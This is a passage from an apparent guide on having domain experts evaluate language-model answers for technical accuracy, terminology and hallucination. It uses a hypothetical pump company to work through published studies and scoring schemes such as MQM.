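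Both can be right, because the best split depends on whether scores vary more between items or between raters. Riley and colleagues worked with translators who regularly do this kind of rating, and they warn that their advice may not hold elsewhere. The pump company won't know in advance how much its engineers differ, so it could have all six read the nine answers to each of four questions, then divide the other 36 questions among them, six each. Each engineer would read 90 answers instead of 60, and the company could use the 36 shared answers to measure how far the engineers agree.

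The company also has to decide what to do when engineers disagree. If one engineer gives an answer 2 and another gives it 0, the average is 1, or "partly correct", which neither of them believes. When they disagree about a fact, they can look it up, which is quick if they have written a short reason with a page number. When they disagree about a judgement, such as whether a warning was necessary, both scores should stand. Either way, the company should keep the original scores and report how many it changed, so that readers can tell a review with many disputes from one with none.

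### Ten engineers and the railway specifications

Russo, Bombini and colleagues (2026) followed much of this advice in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks*, in a situation similar to the pump company's. NIER Engineering and the University of Bologna were building a system to answer engineers' questions about three specifications for European railways, one of them 701 pages long. The system searches the documents for relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Confidentiality agreements required the model to run on NIER's own computers.

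The team tried Mistral, Zephyr and Falcon, three small models available in spring 2024. Ten engineers who knew the specifications wrote the questions and expected answers, and marked the passage each answer came from. The paper reports 67 questions, but its results add up to 68. Each model answered the questions through the same search system. The researchers dropped Falcon early because of faults such as long runs of repeated words. The engineers then scored the other two models' answers without knowing which model had written them, giving 2 for completely correct, 1 for partly correct and 0 for completely wrong. They did this twice, with a new random allocation of answers each time.

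| Round | Model | Correct (2) | Partly correct (1) | Wrong (0) | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mistral | 19 | 25 | 24 | 0.93 |
| 1 | Zephyr | 15 | 36 | 17 | 0.97 |
| 2 | Mistral | 17 | 24 | 27 | 0.85 |
| 2 | Zephyr | 21 | 32 | 15 | 1.09 |
| Both | Mistral | 36 | 49 | 51 | 0.89 |
| Both | Zephyr | 36 | 68 | 32 | 1.03 |

Mistral had more fully correct answers than Zephyr in the first round (19 to 15), but Zephyr had more in the second (21 to 17). If the engineers were scoring the same answers again, as the description suggests, at least six of Zephyr's answers rose to a 2 just because someone read them again. If the company had stopped after one round and counted only fully correct answers, it would have chosen Mistral. Zephyr had the higher mean score in both rounds, but its first-round lead was only three points out of a possible 136, which could be chance.

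The team chose Zephyr because the two models tied on fully correct answers and Zephyr had fewer wrong ones. Zephyr comes out ahead under any rule that gives a partly correct answer more credit than a wrong one. In safety work, though, a partly correct answer isn't obviously better, because engineers will probably notice nonsense but may act on an answer that is right in three sentences and wrong in the fourth. A team that feared partly correct answers most would have picked Mistral, which had 49 of them to Zephyr's 68. Neither model was good, since only 36 of each model's 136 scores were 2s.

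Five other employees later tested the finished system, rating its answers from 1 to 4. Russo and colleagues report that the average rose from 1.25 for the first release to 2.69 for the second. But the percentages they give for the first release (44% of answers rated 1, 13% rated 2, 20% rated 3 and 23% rated 4) average 2.22. On a scale from 0 to 3, the same answers would average 1.22, so the 1.25 probably comes from a scale that starts at 0. The percentages for the second release do fit 2.69 on the 1 to 4 scale. The real improvement was therefore probably about half a point rather than the reported 1.44.

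The third release averaged 3.21. For this version, the team changed how the system processes tables and replaced Zephyr with a newer model, Gemma 3, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the new model. The testers still gave 15% of answers the lowest score. The main cause seemed to be the search, which performed poorly when an answer depended on details scattered through the documents.

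### Seventeen practitioners and eleven models

The railway team wanted to choose one model for one task. Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA*, wanted to know how well general models do across a profession. LCA, or life cycle assessment, estimates a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. Eleven models answered questions on 22 tasks without access to documents or search, and 17 practitioners wrote 168 reviews without seeing the models' names. They used five main criteria:

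| Criterion | What reviewers decided | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific accuracy | How accurate the answer is | 1 to 4 |
| Explainability | How well the answer explains itself, whether or not its citations are correct | 1 to 4 |
| Robustness | Whether it contains inaccurate or misleading information | Yes or no |
| Verifiability | Whether each citation exists, is relevant and is accessible | A category for each citation |
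| Instruction following | Whether it has the expected format | Yes or no |

On the four-point scales, 1 meant poor, 2 average, 3 good and 4 "expert / better than human".

Reviewers found inaccurate or misleading information in 37.2% of responses, ranging from 25% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models to 62.5% for DeepSeek-r1. This isn't a rate of factual errors, because one error was enough for a response to count, and in the trial phase some reviewers said they might count an accurate answer as misleading because of its explanation or formatting. Donaldson and colleagues say elsewhere that around one in five answers contained factual errors, but they don't explain how this relates to the 37.2%. Their chart for the 37.2% result also shows 196 responses instead of 168. That percentage fits 73 out of 196 but no whole number out of 168, so it probably includes reviews that they excluded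 from the other results.

The models' ranking depends on the criterion. Llama 4 Maverick shared the lowest rate of inaccurate or misleading answers but tied for sixth on scientific accuracy. Reviewers also didn't judge every model on the same tasks, because the survey platform assigned answers at random and there weren't enough reviewers to cover them all. If every model answered all 22 tasks, there were 242 answers, and at least 74 got no review. A model could do well partly because reviewers happened to read its answers to easy questions.

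Few answers had more than one reviewer, so Donaldson and colleagues couldn't measure agreement between reviewers. They used the standard error of each model's average as a substitute, but the standard error shrinks as reviews accumulate, even if experts disagree just as much. It also mixes disagreement between experts with differences between tasks. The reviewers' expertise is uncertain too. The study asked for five years' experience but relied on self-reports, and it recruited partly through social media.

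Reviewers drew a coloured box around each reference in an answer to mark it as correct and relevant, irrelevant, nonexistent or inaccessible. For some models, up to 40% of citations were nonexistent. Reviewers found no nonexistent citations from the Claude, Mistral, Nova and OpenAI models, but they checked so few that Donaldson and colleagues conclude only that the rate is below about 10%. These models were citing from memory, and a system that searches real documents should produce fewer nonexistent references.

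The formula for the hallucination rate has a mistake. For each answer, the paper gives it as

h = x / N

where x is the number of correct citations and N is the number of citations in the answer. A model with only correct citations would therefore have a hallucination rate of 100%. Since the results describe models with no invented citations as having none, the actual calculation was probably different, but readers can't tell what it was. Take an answer with ten citations, of which six are correct, two don't exist, one is irrelevant and one is behind a paywall. The printed formula gives 60%, counting everything that isn't correct gives 40%, and counting only invented sources gives 20%.

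Another flaw affected only DeepSeek-r1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The survey showed the reasoning and the answer as one continuous text, which confused reviewers. DeepSeek-r1 got the lowest score for explanation, 2.13 out of 4, and Donaldson and colleagues blame the display. The display also makes the model's low accuracy score and high rate of misleading answers hard to interpret. A pilot in which someone looked at one answer from each model exactly as reviewers would see it could have caught the problem.

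### Sixty developers and their favourite models

In Rasheed, Waseem and colleagues (2025), *Large Language Models for Code Generation*, software developers judged whole models instead of scoring individual answers. Sixty developers from 11 countries used a website that offered eight models, according to the paper, although only six or seven appear in its lists. Each developer chose a model by name, described a project and received code. They entered 253 descriptions, then answered a questionnaire about which model was best and which was worst.

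GPT-4o got 31 votes for best model and Llama 3.2 3B got 17. The paper gives Mixtral seven votes in one place and nine in another. It is also inconsistent about how many people took part. It describes 157 invitations that led to 14 valid responses, but reports results from 60 people.

Many developers gave accuracy as a reason for their vote, such as code that used the right libraries. But four who voted for GPT-4o praised the easy interface and workflow, which were the same for every model. Among those who voted for Llama, four liked its speed and three liked its low cost. Speed, cost and the interface are sensible reasons to like a tool, but they have nothing to do with whether the code is correct. Developers also saw the models' names and wrote their own prompts, so a model could have won votes because of its reputation or because it was given an easy project.

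On questions of taste, developers can disagree about two working programs without any of them being wrong. Mokhova and colleagues showed 73 developers pairs of programs that solved the same problem but differed in ways such as the amount of commenting. For one pair, a developer gave the heavily commented version the highest possible score, while two others clearly preferred the sparsely commented one.

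People may even prefer the model they perform worse with. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how quickly 243 programmers, mostly students, completed tasks with different models. Among those using chat, programmers with the larger of two CodeLlama models finished tasks 23% faster than those with the smaller one. Yet the larger model was rated less helpful, with a score of 3.3 out of 10 compared with 4.2 for the smaller one. One likely reason is that its replies took about ten seconds instead of five.

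Asking developers for their favourite model is a poor way to find out which one makes the fewest mistakes. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that overall preference scores give too little weight to factual errors, and that people prefer answers that sound assertive. Correctness still matters to people, though. *SWE-IF* (2025) compared 31 models and found that code correctness and instruction following together predicted human preference much better than either alone.

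### What each design can support

The three studies would justify different decisions:

| Study | Reasonable conclusion | Conclusion that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Russo and colleagues | Zephyr gave fewer wrong answers than Mistral to these questions with this search system | Zephyr was good enough to use, or better for railway work in general |
| Donaldson and colleagues | Practitioners often found problems when models answered from memory, including invented citations | The model with the highest average is the best one for life cycle assessment |
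| Rasheed and colleagues | More of these developers liked working with GPT-4o than with any other model | GPT-4o wrote the most accurate code |

The railway design suits the pump company best, because every model gets the same questions and documents and the engineers don't know which model they are scoring. The company could also use the life cycle study's separate criteria, so that a clear explanation doesn't raise a wrong answer's accuracy score. Neither design covers what the developers noticed about speed and ease of use, so the engineers could try the two most accurate models for a week, with the names visible, and say which they would rather work with. If they prefer the less accurate one, the company will know how much accuracy it would give up by choosing it.

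## Judging technical accuracy and terminology

Two engineers can find the same faults in an answer and still give it different scores for accuracy. They may disagree about whether any error should fail the whole answer or the correct parts should still earn credit, and about whether to penalize a missing step.

At the pump company, the standards for technical accuracy come from the manual, the current bulletins and ordinary engineering knowledge, and they often apply only under certain conditions. For example, a torque figure for dry bolts is wrong for oiled ones, because oil reduces friction and the same torque stretches the bolt further.

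Suppose an engineer asks how to replace a pump's seal, and a model gives this 60-word answer:

> Seals wear and need regular replacement. Lock out the motor, close the suction and discharge valves, and drain the casing. Fit the new seal and a new gasket, then tighten the housing bolts to 80 Nm in a cross pattern. Reopen both valves and let trapped air out through the bleed valve before you restart the pump.

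The manual's procedure is nearly the same, but it sets the torque at 60 newton metres (Nm) and calls the last valve a "vent valve". It also ends with a low-speed run to check for leaks.

### One answer, several scores

If each instruction counts as a claim, the answer makes ten claims, and only the torque is wrong. It scores 90% when reviewers grade each claim, but fails when they grade the whole answer as accurate or inaccurate.

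Scoring whole answers instead of individual claims can change which model wins. Suppose each answer contains ten claims. Model A gets one claim wrong in every answer, while model B gets eight answers out of ten completely right and every claim in the other two wrong. A wins on claims, 90% to 80%, but B wins on whole answers, 80% to 0%. A technician who follows a procedure from start to finish needs the whole answer to be right, so the company should prefer the whole-answer score for procedures.

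Claims are also hard to count. "Close the suction and discharge valves" could be one claim or two. A model can also raise its percentage by adding correct but unimportant claims. With ten more correct remarks about pumps, the answer above would score 95% and still give the wrong torque. To keep the counts comparable, one person could divide each answer into claims and give all the engineers the same list.

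A list of the answer's claims can't include the leak check it left out, so to catch omissions, someone has to write down beforehand what a good answer must contain. The manual's procedure has ten points and the answer gets eight right, so it covers 80% of what the engineer needs. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* also treats correctness and completeness separately, so an answer can be correct but incomplete, or the reverse. In one of its examples, a system correctly named four measurements of a microphone's performance but left out the test conditions, such as the frequency and sound pressure. The experts considered the answer misleading without them.

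An answer can be useless even if every claim in it is true. One scientist in that study asked how diffractive optics are made and got a description of their properties and uses. "None of it's wrong," the scientist said. "But it's not the question that was asked."

### Points for errors: MQM and DQF-MQM

Translation companies graded flawed translations long before language models existed. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), from a European research project in the early 2010s, is a catalogue of error types from which users pick the ones that matter to them. TAUS, a translation industry organisation, had a similar list called the Dynamic Quality Framework (DQF), and the two groups combined their lists as DQF-MQM. A reviewer marks the faulty words, chooses an error category and rates the error's severity. The translators in the studies by Riley and colleagues and Song and colleagues used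 a version of MQM.

The main DQF-MQM categories also fit technical answers fairly well:

| Category | What it covers | Example at the pump company |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Content that the writer changed, added or left out | The wrong torque |
| Terminology | Terms that break the glossary or vary within the text | "Bleed valve" for "vent valve" |
| Fluency | Grammar, spelling and punctuation | "The valves is closed" |
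| Style | Awkward wording or a breach of house style | An opening remark nobody asked for |
| Locale convention | Local formats for units, dates and numbers | Torque in pound-feet at a plant that uses newton metres |
| Design | Layout and formatting | Ten steps in one paragraph |
| Verity | Content that doesn't fit the reader's circumstances | An American safety rule in instructions for a Polish plant |

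In translation, accuracy means matching the source, a narrower standard than technical accuracy. A translator who reproduces a wrong torque figure from the source has made no accuracy error. Similarly, a model that repeats outdated information from a manual is accurate in the translator's sense but technically inaccurate. Engineers reviewing the answers therefore need to know whether to check them against the manual or the equipment it describes.

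Severity has four levels. A neutral mark records a change the reviewer would like but costs nothing. A minor error doesn't get in the reader's way, a major one makes the text harder to understand or use, and a critical one makes it unfit for use or could cause harm. A common scale deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. If 80 Nm could crack the housing, an engineer might score the answer like this:

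| Error | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 Nm instead of 60 Nm | Accuracy | Critical | 25 |
| No leak check | Accuracy | Major | 5 |
| "Bleed valve" instead of "vent valve" | Terminology | Minor | 1 |
| Opening remark about wear | Style | Minor | 1 |

The points add up to 32. A simple way to turn them into a score is to divide by the length of the text:

score = 100 × (1 − points / words) = 100 × (1 − 32 / 60) ≈ 47

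If a second engineer considers the torque error major instead of critical, the total falls to 12 points and the score rises to 80. The two engineers' scores would then differ by 33 points, even though they found the same four errors. The company can reduce such gaps by agreeing on examples of each severity before the review. For instance, it could decide that any wrong figure that could damage a pump or injure someone is critical.

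Dividing by the number of words makes sense for translations, because all translations of a text have roughly the same length, but language models' answers vary in length. If the model spread the same four errors over 240 words, the answer would score 87, although a technician who followed it would still crack the housing. For comparing models, it is safer to add up the points per question without dividing by the number of words. The company should also report critical errors separately, because otherwise one cracked housing counts the same as 25 unwelcome remarks.

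### An error list made by scientists

The expert schema has a category for a true answer to the wrong question. MQM has no obvious equivalent, because translations don't answer questions. To build the schema, two scientists wrote 68 questions about their own published papers on subjects such as aircraft noise. A search system with Mixtral-8x7B, a small model from 2023, answered the questions from the papers.

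The scientists then labelled the faults in the answers to their own questions, and a developer of language systems labelled all 68. They produced 49 different labels, of which 20 came from both sides, 15 only from the scientists and 14 only from the developer. On one answer about testing an array of microphones, the developer noted that details were missing. The scientist noted that the answer had skipped the main test, which had taught the team most of what it learned about improving the array. In three two-hour meetings, the whole research team grouped the labels into seven categories, which contain 20 error patterns in the final version:

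| Category | Example from the study |
|---|---|
| Incorrect answer | Differences of "less than 2%" and up to 16%, where the paper had 1% to 14% |
| Hallucination | A reference to page 13 of a ten-page article |
| Incomplete answer | A comparison that left out a whole paper |
| Question interpretation | Design goals in reply to a question about results |
| Synthesis issues | Several papers described one by one, with no connection between them |
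| Formatting issues | A long reply to a simple question, or the wrong mathematical symbol |
| System failures | A claim that the paper didn't contain something it did contain |

The researchers tested the list with ten other scientists from NASA's Langley Research Center. Each scientist wrote twelve questions about three of their own papers. In a two-hour session, each first commented freely on the answers, then reviewed them again using a list of 34 questions based on the schema.

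Without the list, all ten scientists noticed that the system had misunderstood something in a paper, and eight noticed wrong details. But only one set out to check the citations. The others found false citations by accident, if at all, such as when a scientist saw mistakes in their own name. With the list, many more found citation errors. The paper's table shows eight, although its text names only five.

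Everyone used the list second, so some of these discoveries may come from reading the answers again. But rereading should have turned up other errors too. Five scientists had noticed self-contradictions without the list, and the second round added none. Lack of knowledge can't explain the missed citations either, because the scientists had written the papers. The researchers suspect that the scientists didn't know models invent citations, and that checking references takes up much of a short session.

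The pump company's engineers could easily make the same mistake with revision numbers and page references. An engineer who knows that 60 Nm is right has little reason to open the page that the answer cites, and a technician who later relies on that page may not find the value there. One person should therefore be assigned to open every cited page. The researchers suggest letting software check citations, page numbers and notation first, partly because the scientists found the 34 questions tiring.

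### Consistent terms and correct terms

Consistent terminology is easier to measure than accuracy. Suppose a model writes software documentation that mentions one component 20 times, calling it a "gateway" 14 times, a "broker" 4 times and a "proxy" twice. The most common term covers 14 of the 20 mentions, so the terminology is 70% consistent.

Terminological correctness depends on which term the field or organisation prescribes. If the company's glossary prescribes "gateway", the same text is also 70% correct, but the two numbers can differ widely:

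| Text | Consistency | Correctness if the glossary prescribes "gateway" |
|---|---|---|
| "Gateway" 14 times, "broker" 4, "proxy" 2 | 70% | 70% |
| "Broker" 14 times, "gateway" 6 | 70% | 30% |
| "Broker" 20 times | 100% | 0% |
| "Gateway" 20 times | 100% | 100% |

The two faults also mislead readers in different ways. Readers of the first text may think the system has three components. In software, a gateway is usually a point of entry to a system, while a broker receives messages and passes them on to other programs. Readers of the third text will know there is one component but may look for a message queue that doesn't exist.

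DQF-MQM and the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) both list the two faults as separate errors. For its terminology competition, WMT (2026) defines the success rate as the percentage of terms that a system translates as the dictionary prescribes. It measures consistency by counting how many translations of a term in a text differ from the most frequent one.

Each system also translates the texts without a dictionary, with a proper one and, in one part of the competition, with a dictionary of ordinary words drawn at random from the texts. The random dictionary shows whether a system improves because it has the right terms or just because it has more material to work with. The pump company could do part of this by running each model with and without the company's glossary. A model that uses the right terms only with the glossary is still usable, as long as the company always supplies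 it.

According to the organisers, systems in the 2025 competition were nearly perfect on single sentences, but their translations of whole documents still needed much improvement. One likely reason is that a sentence seldom mentions the same thing twice, so a system has little chance to be inconsistent. The seal answer has the same limitation, since it names the vent valve only once. To measure consistency, the company would have to count the different names a model uses for the valve across all its answers, or ask for a longer document.

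Language models can struggle to follow a glossary even when translating sentence by sentence. *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (Gebeşçe, Safa and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on translating scientific texts from English to Turkish, with 3,300 pairs of sentences and 10,157 pairs of terms that experts had checked. The organisers' summary, GGLab's *Sigturk Shared Task Eacl26* (2026), reports that a small, specially trained model beat GPT-5.2 at correcting translations using a glossary. Models still followed expert terminology much less well than human experts did.

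### When another term is also right

Different words for the same thing aren't always a mistake. A writer may introduce "the API gateway" and then call it "the gateway". An engineer may ask about a "bleed valve" because everyone on the factory floor uses that name, even though the manual uses another. A helpful answer would use the engineer's term once and then give the manual's.

In *On the Use of LLMs for Specialised Terminology*, Minder, Wisniewski and Kübler (2026) allowed for this when they asked four models for the French equivalents of 160 English terms, half from the Earth and environmental sciences and half from language technology. For each term, the models could give a main equivalent, secondary ones and rare ones. A professional translator checked the answers against term databases and collections of specialist texts. A model got full credit for listing the established French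 term as the main equivalent, partial credit for listing it lower down, and no credit for leaving it out.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average score and GPT-4o the lowest, while DeepSeek's results varied least between subjects and prompts. Both GPT models did better when they first had to translate a sentence containing the term, but Claude did better when asked for the term alone.

The scoring is lenient about the order of the terms but strict about their form. For "isotope systematics", a model gave *systématique isotopique*, where specialists more often write *systématique des isotopes*. For "volatile cycling", a model gave a phrase about *recyclage* (recycling), which is a different process. Neither answer got credit because both missed the established term, although a geologist would probably understand the first and could be misled by the second. Severity levels like those in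 MQM would distinguish the two errors.

Minder and colleagues had only one translator judge the answers, so we don't know how often a second would have accepted a term that the first rejected. The models' stated confidence was a little higher on average for correct terms, but it was often very high for wrong ones too. When the researchers told Claude to support each term with a scientific source and an example sentence, it found fewer of the right terms. Most of the sources didn't exist, and every example sentence was invented.

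The pump company could handle synonyms by marking each term in its glossary as preferred, allowed or forbidden. If the software company in the earlier example allowed "proxy" as well as "gateway", the first text's correctness would rise from 70% to 80%. "Safety valve" would belong on the pump company's forbidden list if it is the name of another part. If it is only an old name for the relief valve, the company might allow it in answers but not in new manuals.

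### Terminology as a separate score

A single score for accuracy mixes factual errors with misused terms. In *Eye of Judgement*, Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025) have experts score factual accuracy and correctness of terminology separately for many tasks in POLLUX, a test of how well language models write Russian. The experts wrote 2,100 prompts and judged 11,500 answers from seven models, using about 16 criteria per answer. They score each criterion from 0 to 2 (inadequate, acceptable or excellent) and give a written reason.

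POLLUX's criteria are not equally precise. For science and mathematics exercises, a single criterion covers grammar, style, formatting and "incorrect use of terminology, or lack of it", so a zero could reflect a problem with any of these. Another criterion, for tasks such as writing instructions, lowers the score of an answer that uses terms without explaining them. An answer could therefore gain points for using the proper term and lose points for not explaining it. This is sensible if the two scores stay separate, because the company can then decide whether it is writing for engineers or for new apprentices.

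Scoring each criterion separately takes time. The POLLUX reviewers spent an average of 3.1 minutes on each criterion and about 50 minutes on a whole answer. At that speed, one of the pump company's engineers would need about 14 hours to score 90 answers for accuracy, terminology and speculation. These answers are short, so the engineers might be faster, but the company should time a few before setting a deadline.

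De Luca, Santilli and colleagues (2026), in *CIAO*, also asked about terminology separately. The CIAO tool uses a language model to document a program's architecture, meaning its main parts and how they fit together. It sends the model the program's code with a different prompt for each of eight sections, and the model writes all the sections at the same time. No section can take its terms from another, so the same component could easily be called a gateway in one section and a broker in another.

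The researchers used focus groups to choose a model, which is rare in comparisons of technical accuracy. They had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 and Mistral Large 2 document three programs supplied by developers who knew them, then discussed the results in the groups. The groups considered accuracy, whether terms and relationships were consistent across sections, invented or speculative content, and whether the text followed the template. The researchers chose GPT-5 because its output was the most accurate and stable and was less speculative. They report no scores for this comparison, so readers can't judge how close the models were. They also don't report who took part, how many people there were, or whether participants knew which model had written each text.

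In the main study, 22 people each reviewed GPT-5's documentation of a program they had worked on themselves. All had experience of software development, although 20 of them were researchers or doctoral students. They answered on a five-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree:

| Statement about the documentation | Agree or strongly agree | Neutral | Disagree or strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
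| It uses appropriate terms for software architecture | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| It is internally consistent | 17 | 2 | 3 |
| It corresponds to the program's architecture | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| It is complete | 14 | 4 | 4 |

Only 11 of the 22 agreed that they would use it as a reliable reference. The written comments help explain why. The researchers counted 32 remarks about faults in diagrams, such as missing classes, 14 about how the documentation showed the program's installation and operation, and six about inconsistencies.

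People asked about their own programs are well placed to recognize mistakes, but they may also like seeing their work presented in professional language. De Luca and colleagues point out that they measured perceptions, not whether the documentation was correct. The statement about terms also covers only the general vocabulary of software architecture. A text could use "component" and "interface" correctly and still call the gateway a broker. To check for that, a developer would have to count the names, as in the earlier example, rather than agree or disagree with a statement about the whole document.

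### Whether the right words mean the right content

Reviewers who are short of time may take good terminology as a sign that an answer is sound. This has some basis, because specialists learn terms together with the ideas behind them, and a wrong term often reveals a wrong idea. In the study behind the expert schema, the system took "BVI noise" to mean "Boundary Value Problem" noise instead of blade vortex interaction noise, which comes from helicopters, and so it discussed the wrong kind of sound source. An expert who saw the wrong name would have known to distrust the explanation that followed.

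Correct terminology is much weaker evidence, because language models learn from specialist texts and can reproduce their vocabulary without getting the substance right. When asked what a diffractive optic is, the same system replied that it changes light "through processes such as reflection, refraction, absorption, and diffusion". These are all real optical terms, but the list omits diffraction, the process by which a diffractive optic works. Models in a Polish legal examination also wrote fluent legal language but failed on substance. A prompt can also affect vocabulary directly. CIAO's prompt assigns its model the role of a "Meticulous Software Architect", partly to keep its terminology stable, but this gives the model no new information about the program.

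POLLUX offers some statistical evidence that good terminology and correct facts are only loosely related. The strongest correlation between any two of its criteria was 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most scores were fairly high, and when nearly every answer gets a 1 or a 2, there is little variation to correlate. Inconsistent scoring by reviewers would also lower the correlation. The test's designers had also merged general criteria they thought overlapped, which may have removed pairs with stronger correlations.

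A reviewer can sometimes learn more from wrong terms than from right ones. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are correct, and that it uses the right terms in 90% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. An answer with the right terms then has about an 82% chance of being correct, barely above the original 80%, while an answer with wrong terms has about a 67% chance. An engineer should therefore check details such as torque figures even when the terms are right. If the company can afford a second reader for only some of the answers, it could start with those that use wrong terms.

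## Judging speculative content and hallucination

An answer can use the right terms and get the facts right but still include a claim the model had no grounds for. Suppose the pump company's software includes a function that takes three pressure readings and returns the middle one. Asked to document it, a model describes the three readings correctly, then adds, "The author uses the middle reading to ignore pressure spikes when the motor starts."

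A reviewer should ask two separate questions about this sentence: does the model's source material support it, and is it true? The answers can combine in four ways:

| | The author did have spikes in mind | The author had another reason |
|---|---|---|
| The code has a comment about spikes | Supported and true | Supported but false, for example because the comment refers to an older sensor |
| The code has no such comment | Unsupported but true | Unsupported and false |

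The sentence is speculative in both bottom-row cases. A reviewer who has only the code can answer the first question, but answering the second may require the author. A model's account of what a developer intended is a guess, and *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (2026) warns that nothing guarantees the guess matches the real intention.

The company also has to decide which documents count as source material. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (Sun, Saha and colleagues, 2026) examines the reasons behind 63 changes to five open-source programs. The short messages that programmers attach to their changes mostly gave the goal. The need for the change and the alternatives appeared more often in bug reports and discussions of the proposed code. One message mentioned only that the program was dropping support for a network feature. The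 reason, a bug in Android 4.4 that could crash programs, was in the code's documentation and two bug reports. A reviewer who checked a model's explanation against the message alone would mark the true reason as unsupported.

A third question is whether the model marks the statement as uncertain. "The code gives no reason, but the author may have wanted to ignore spikes" is fair even if the guess is wrong. Too much caution is also a fault. If the manual sets a torque of 60 Nm and the model writes "probably about 60 Nm", a technician may doubt a figure that is certain.

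Models can also remove uncertainty that was in the source. *GADR* (da Silva and Gama, 2026) describes a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro that turns transcripts of software design meetings into records of the team's decisions. The system sometimes recorded an idea as a decision when the team had only discussed it. One student pointed out that the team had considered a Python script without settling on it. A reviewer who searched the transcript for "Python" would find the passage and might wrongly conclude that it supported the record.

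### One text, three hallucination counts

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for different combinations of these faults. *In With the Old* (Lauritsen and Westermann, 2026) used a narrow definition in testing whether GPT-4o could repair flawed legal texts. The two researchers wrote five drafts each of a letter to a landlord, a contract of sale and an employment contract. The model asked for the missing information, they answered, and it wrote a corrected version. They counted a hallucination only if the model introduced an entirely new fact, and found none in the 15 corrected texts.

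One draft letter concerned a water leak that had ruined a tenant's computer. The model wrote that the computer was "an essential item for both my personal and professional activities" and that the leak had caused financial loss. Lauritsen and Westermann didn't count this as hallucination because they accept details that stem directly from a stated fact, though they acknowledge that it could be seen as embellishment. Financial loss follows from a ruined computer, but professional use doesn't, and a tenant who signs the letter is making that claim to the landlord. A text with no hallucinations can still be wrong in other ways. Only one of the five employment contracts followed the instructions, partly because the model changed details that were supposed to stay as they were in the template.

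da Silva and Gama are stricter and treat any unsupported addition as a potential hallucination. In the record of a meeting about an online game, their system wrote that the network should support "500 concurrent connections and 5000+ Daily Active Users". Nobody had mentioned these figures. They came from another project's record, which the system had retrieved as background. The model hadn't made up the numbers, but the document that contained them had nothing to do with this game. In the same way, a torque figure from the manual for a different pump should count as unsupported.

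The legal scholar Mik (2024), in *Caveat Lector*, would reserve the word "hallucination" for outputs that people can check for correctness. A model that cites a nonexistent court case is hallucinating, because whether the case exists has one right answer. But a question about how to argue a case may have several good answers, and even eminent judges can disagree about the same law. For such questions, Mik suggests asking whether an answer is legally "feasible". This avoids calling an unusual opinion a hallucination, but the assessment depends heavily on the reviewer's expertise.

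To see how much the definition matters, suppose a model is given only the code for the pressure function and writes ten statements about it. The code sends the function's result to an alarm.

| Statements | Entirely new facts | Unsupported statements | Checkable and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five correct descriptions of what the code does | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "False alarms waste engineers' time" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
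| "The middle reading is a better choice than the average" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "The author wanted to ignore spikes when the motor starts" (true, but not in the code) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "The function has run without a fault since 2019" (false) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "The delay setting changes the time between readings" (there is no such setting) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The same text has a hallucination rate of 30%, 50% or 20%, depending on the definition. The definition can also change which model does better. If a second model adds six harmless embellishments and invents nothing, it has fewer new facts than the first (0 versus 3) but more unsupported statements (6 versus 5). The company can calculate whichever rate it needs if engineers record separately whether each statement is supported, whether it is true (with a "matter of judgement" option) and whether it is marked as uncertain.

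### Faults behind a near-perfect similarity score

Unsupported statements are easy to miss in text that reads like an expert's. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (Topcu, Husain and colleagues, 2025) compared models' writing with documents about Bulldog, a fictional unmanned military vehicle that finds and neutralizes landmines. A team of experts wrote the documents to teach systems engineering, the work of planning a complex system and fitting its parts together. The researchers divided the documents into about 52 passages of one or two paragraphs and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude to write each passage from a short description of the vehicle. All three models are now old, so their scores are useful only as a test of the method.

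The researchers first measured similarity with MAUVE, a program that compares two collections of text. It gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that their statistical patterns are identical. They tried three versions of the prompts:

| Prompts | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| General request | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| More detail about the content | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
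| The same, with a length limit | 0.9137 | 0.9749 | 0.9932 |

The large increase in the MAUVE score came from adding an instruction such as "no more than four sentences", with each limit based on the length of the experts' passage. A length limit gives a model no knowledge of military vehicles, so a score near 1 is poor evidence that the content is sound. MAUVE also needs at least 50 passages, and preferably well over 100, so this test's sample was close to the minimum.

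The researchers then compared the highest-scoring set, Claude's, with the experts' passages by hand. Two people with different professional backgrounds coded the differences independently, a third combined their findings, and the team looked for counterexamples. They found three kinds of fault:

| Fault | Subject of the passage | Experts' version | Claude's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature requirement | Environment | Comply with environmental laws and treaties | Operate from −20 to +60 °C and in sandstorms, rain, snow and fog |
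| Unsubstantiated estimate | Cost of one vehicle | $0.6 million, with a goal of $0.5 million | $383 million, with a goal of $351 million |
| Overspecification | Protecting troops | Detect mines with a probability above 0.95, with a goal above 0.99 | Protect people, buildings and information from attack, accidents, natural disasters and disease |

The first fault is that Claude sets exact requirements too early. At this stage, the document should describe what users need, and engineers set the requirements later, after analysis. A temperature range that nobody has analysed could rule out a good design, and a hazard missing from the list could go unnoticed. More than half of Claude's answers to 35 prompts of this type contained "shall" statements without proper support. The problem is that Claude had no basis for its limits, not that it used "shall", which the experts also used for costs and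 transport.

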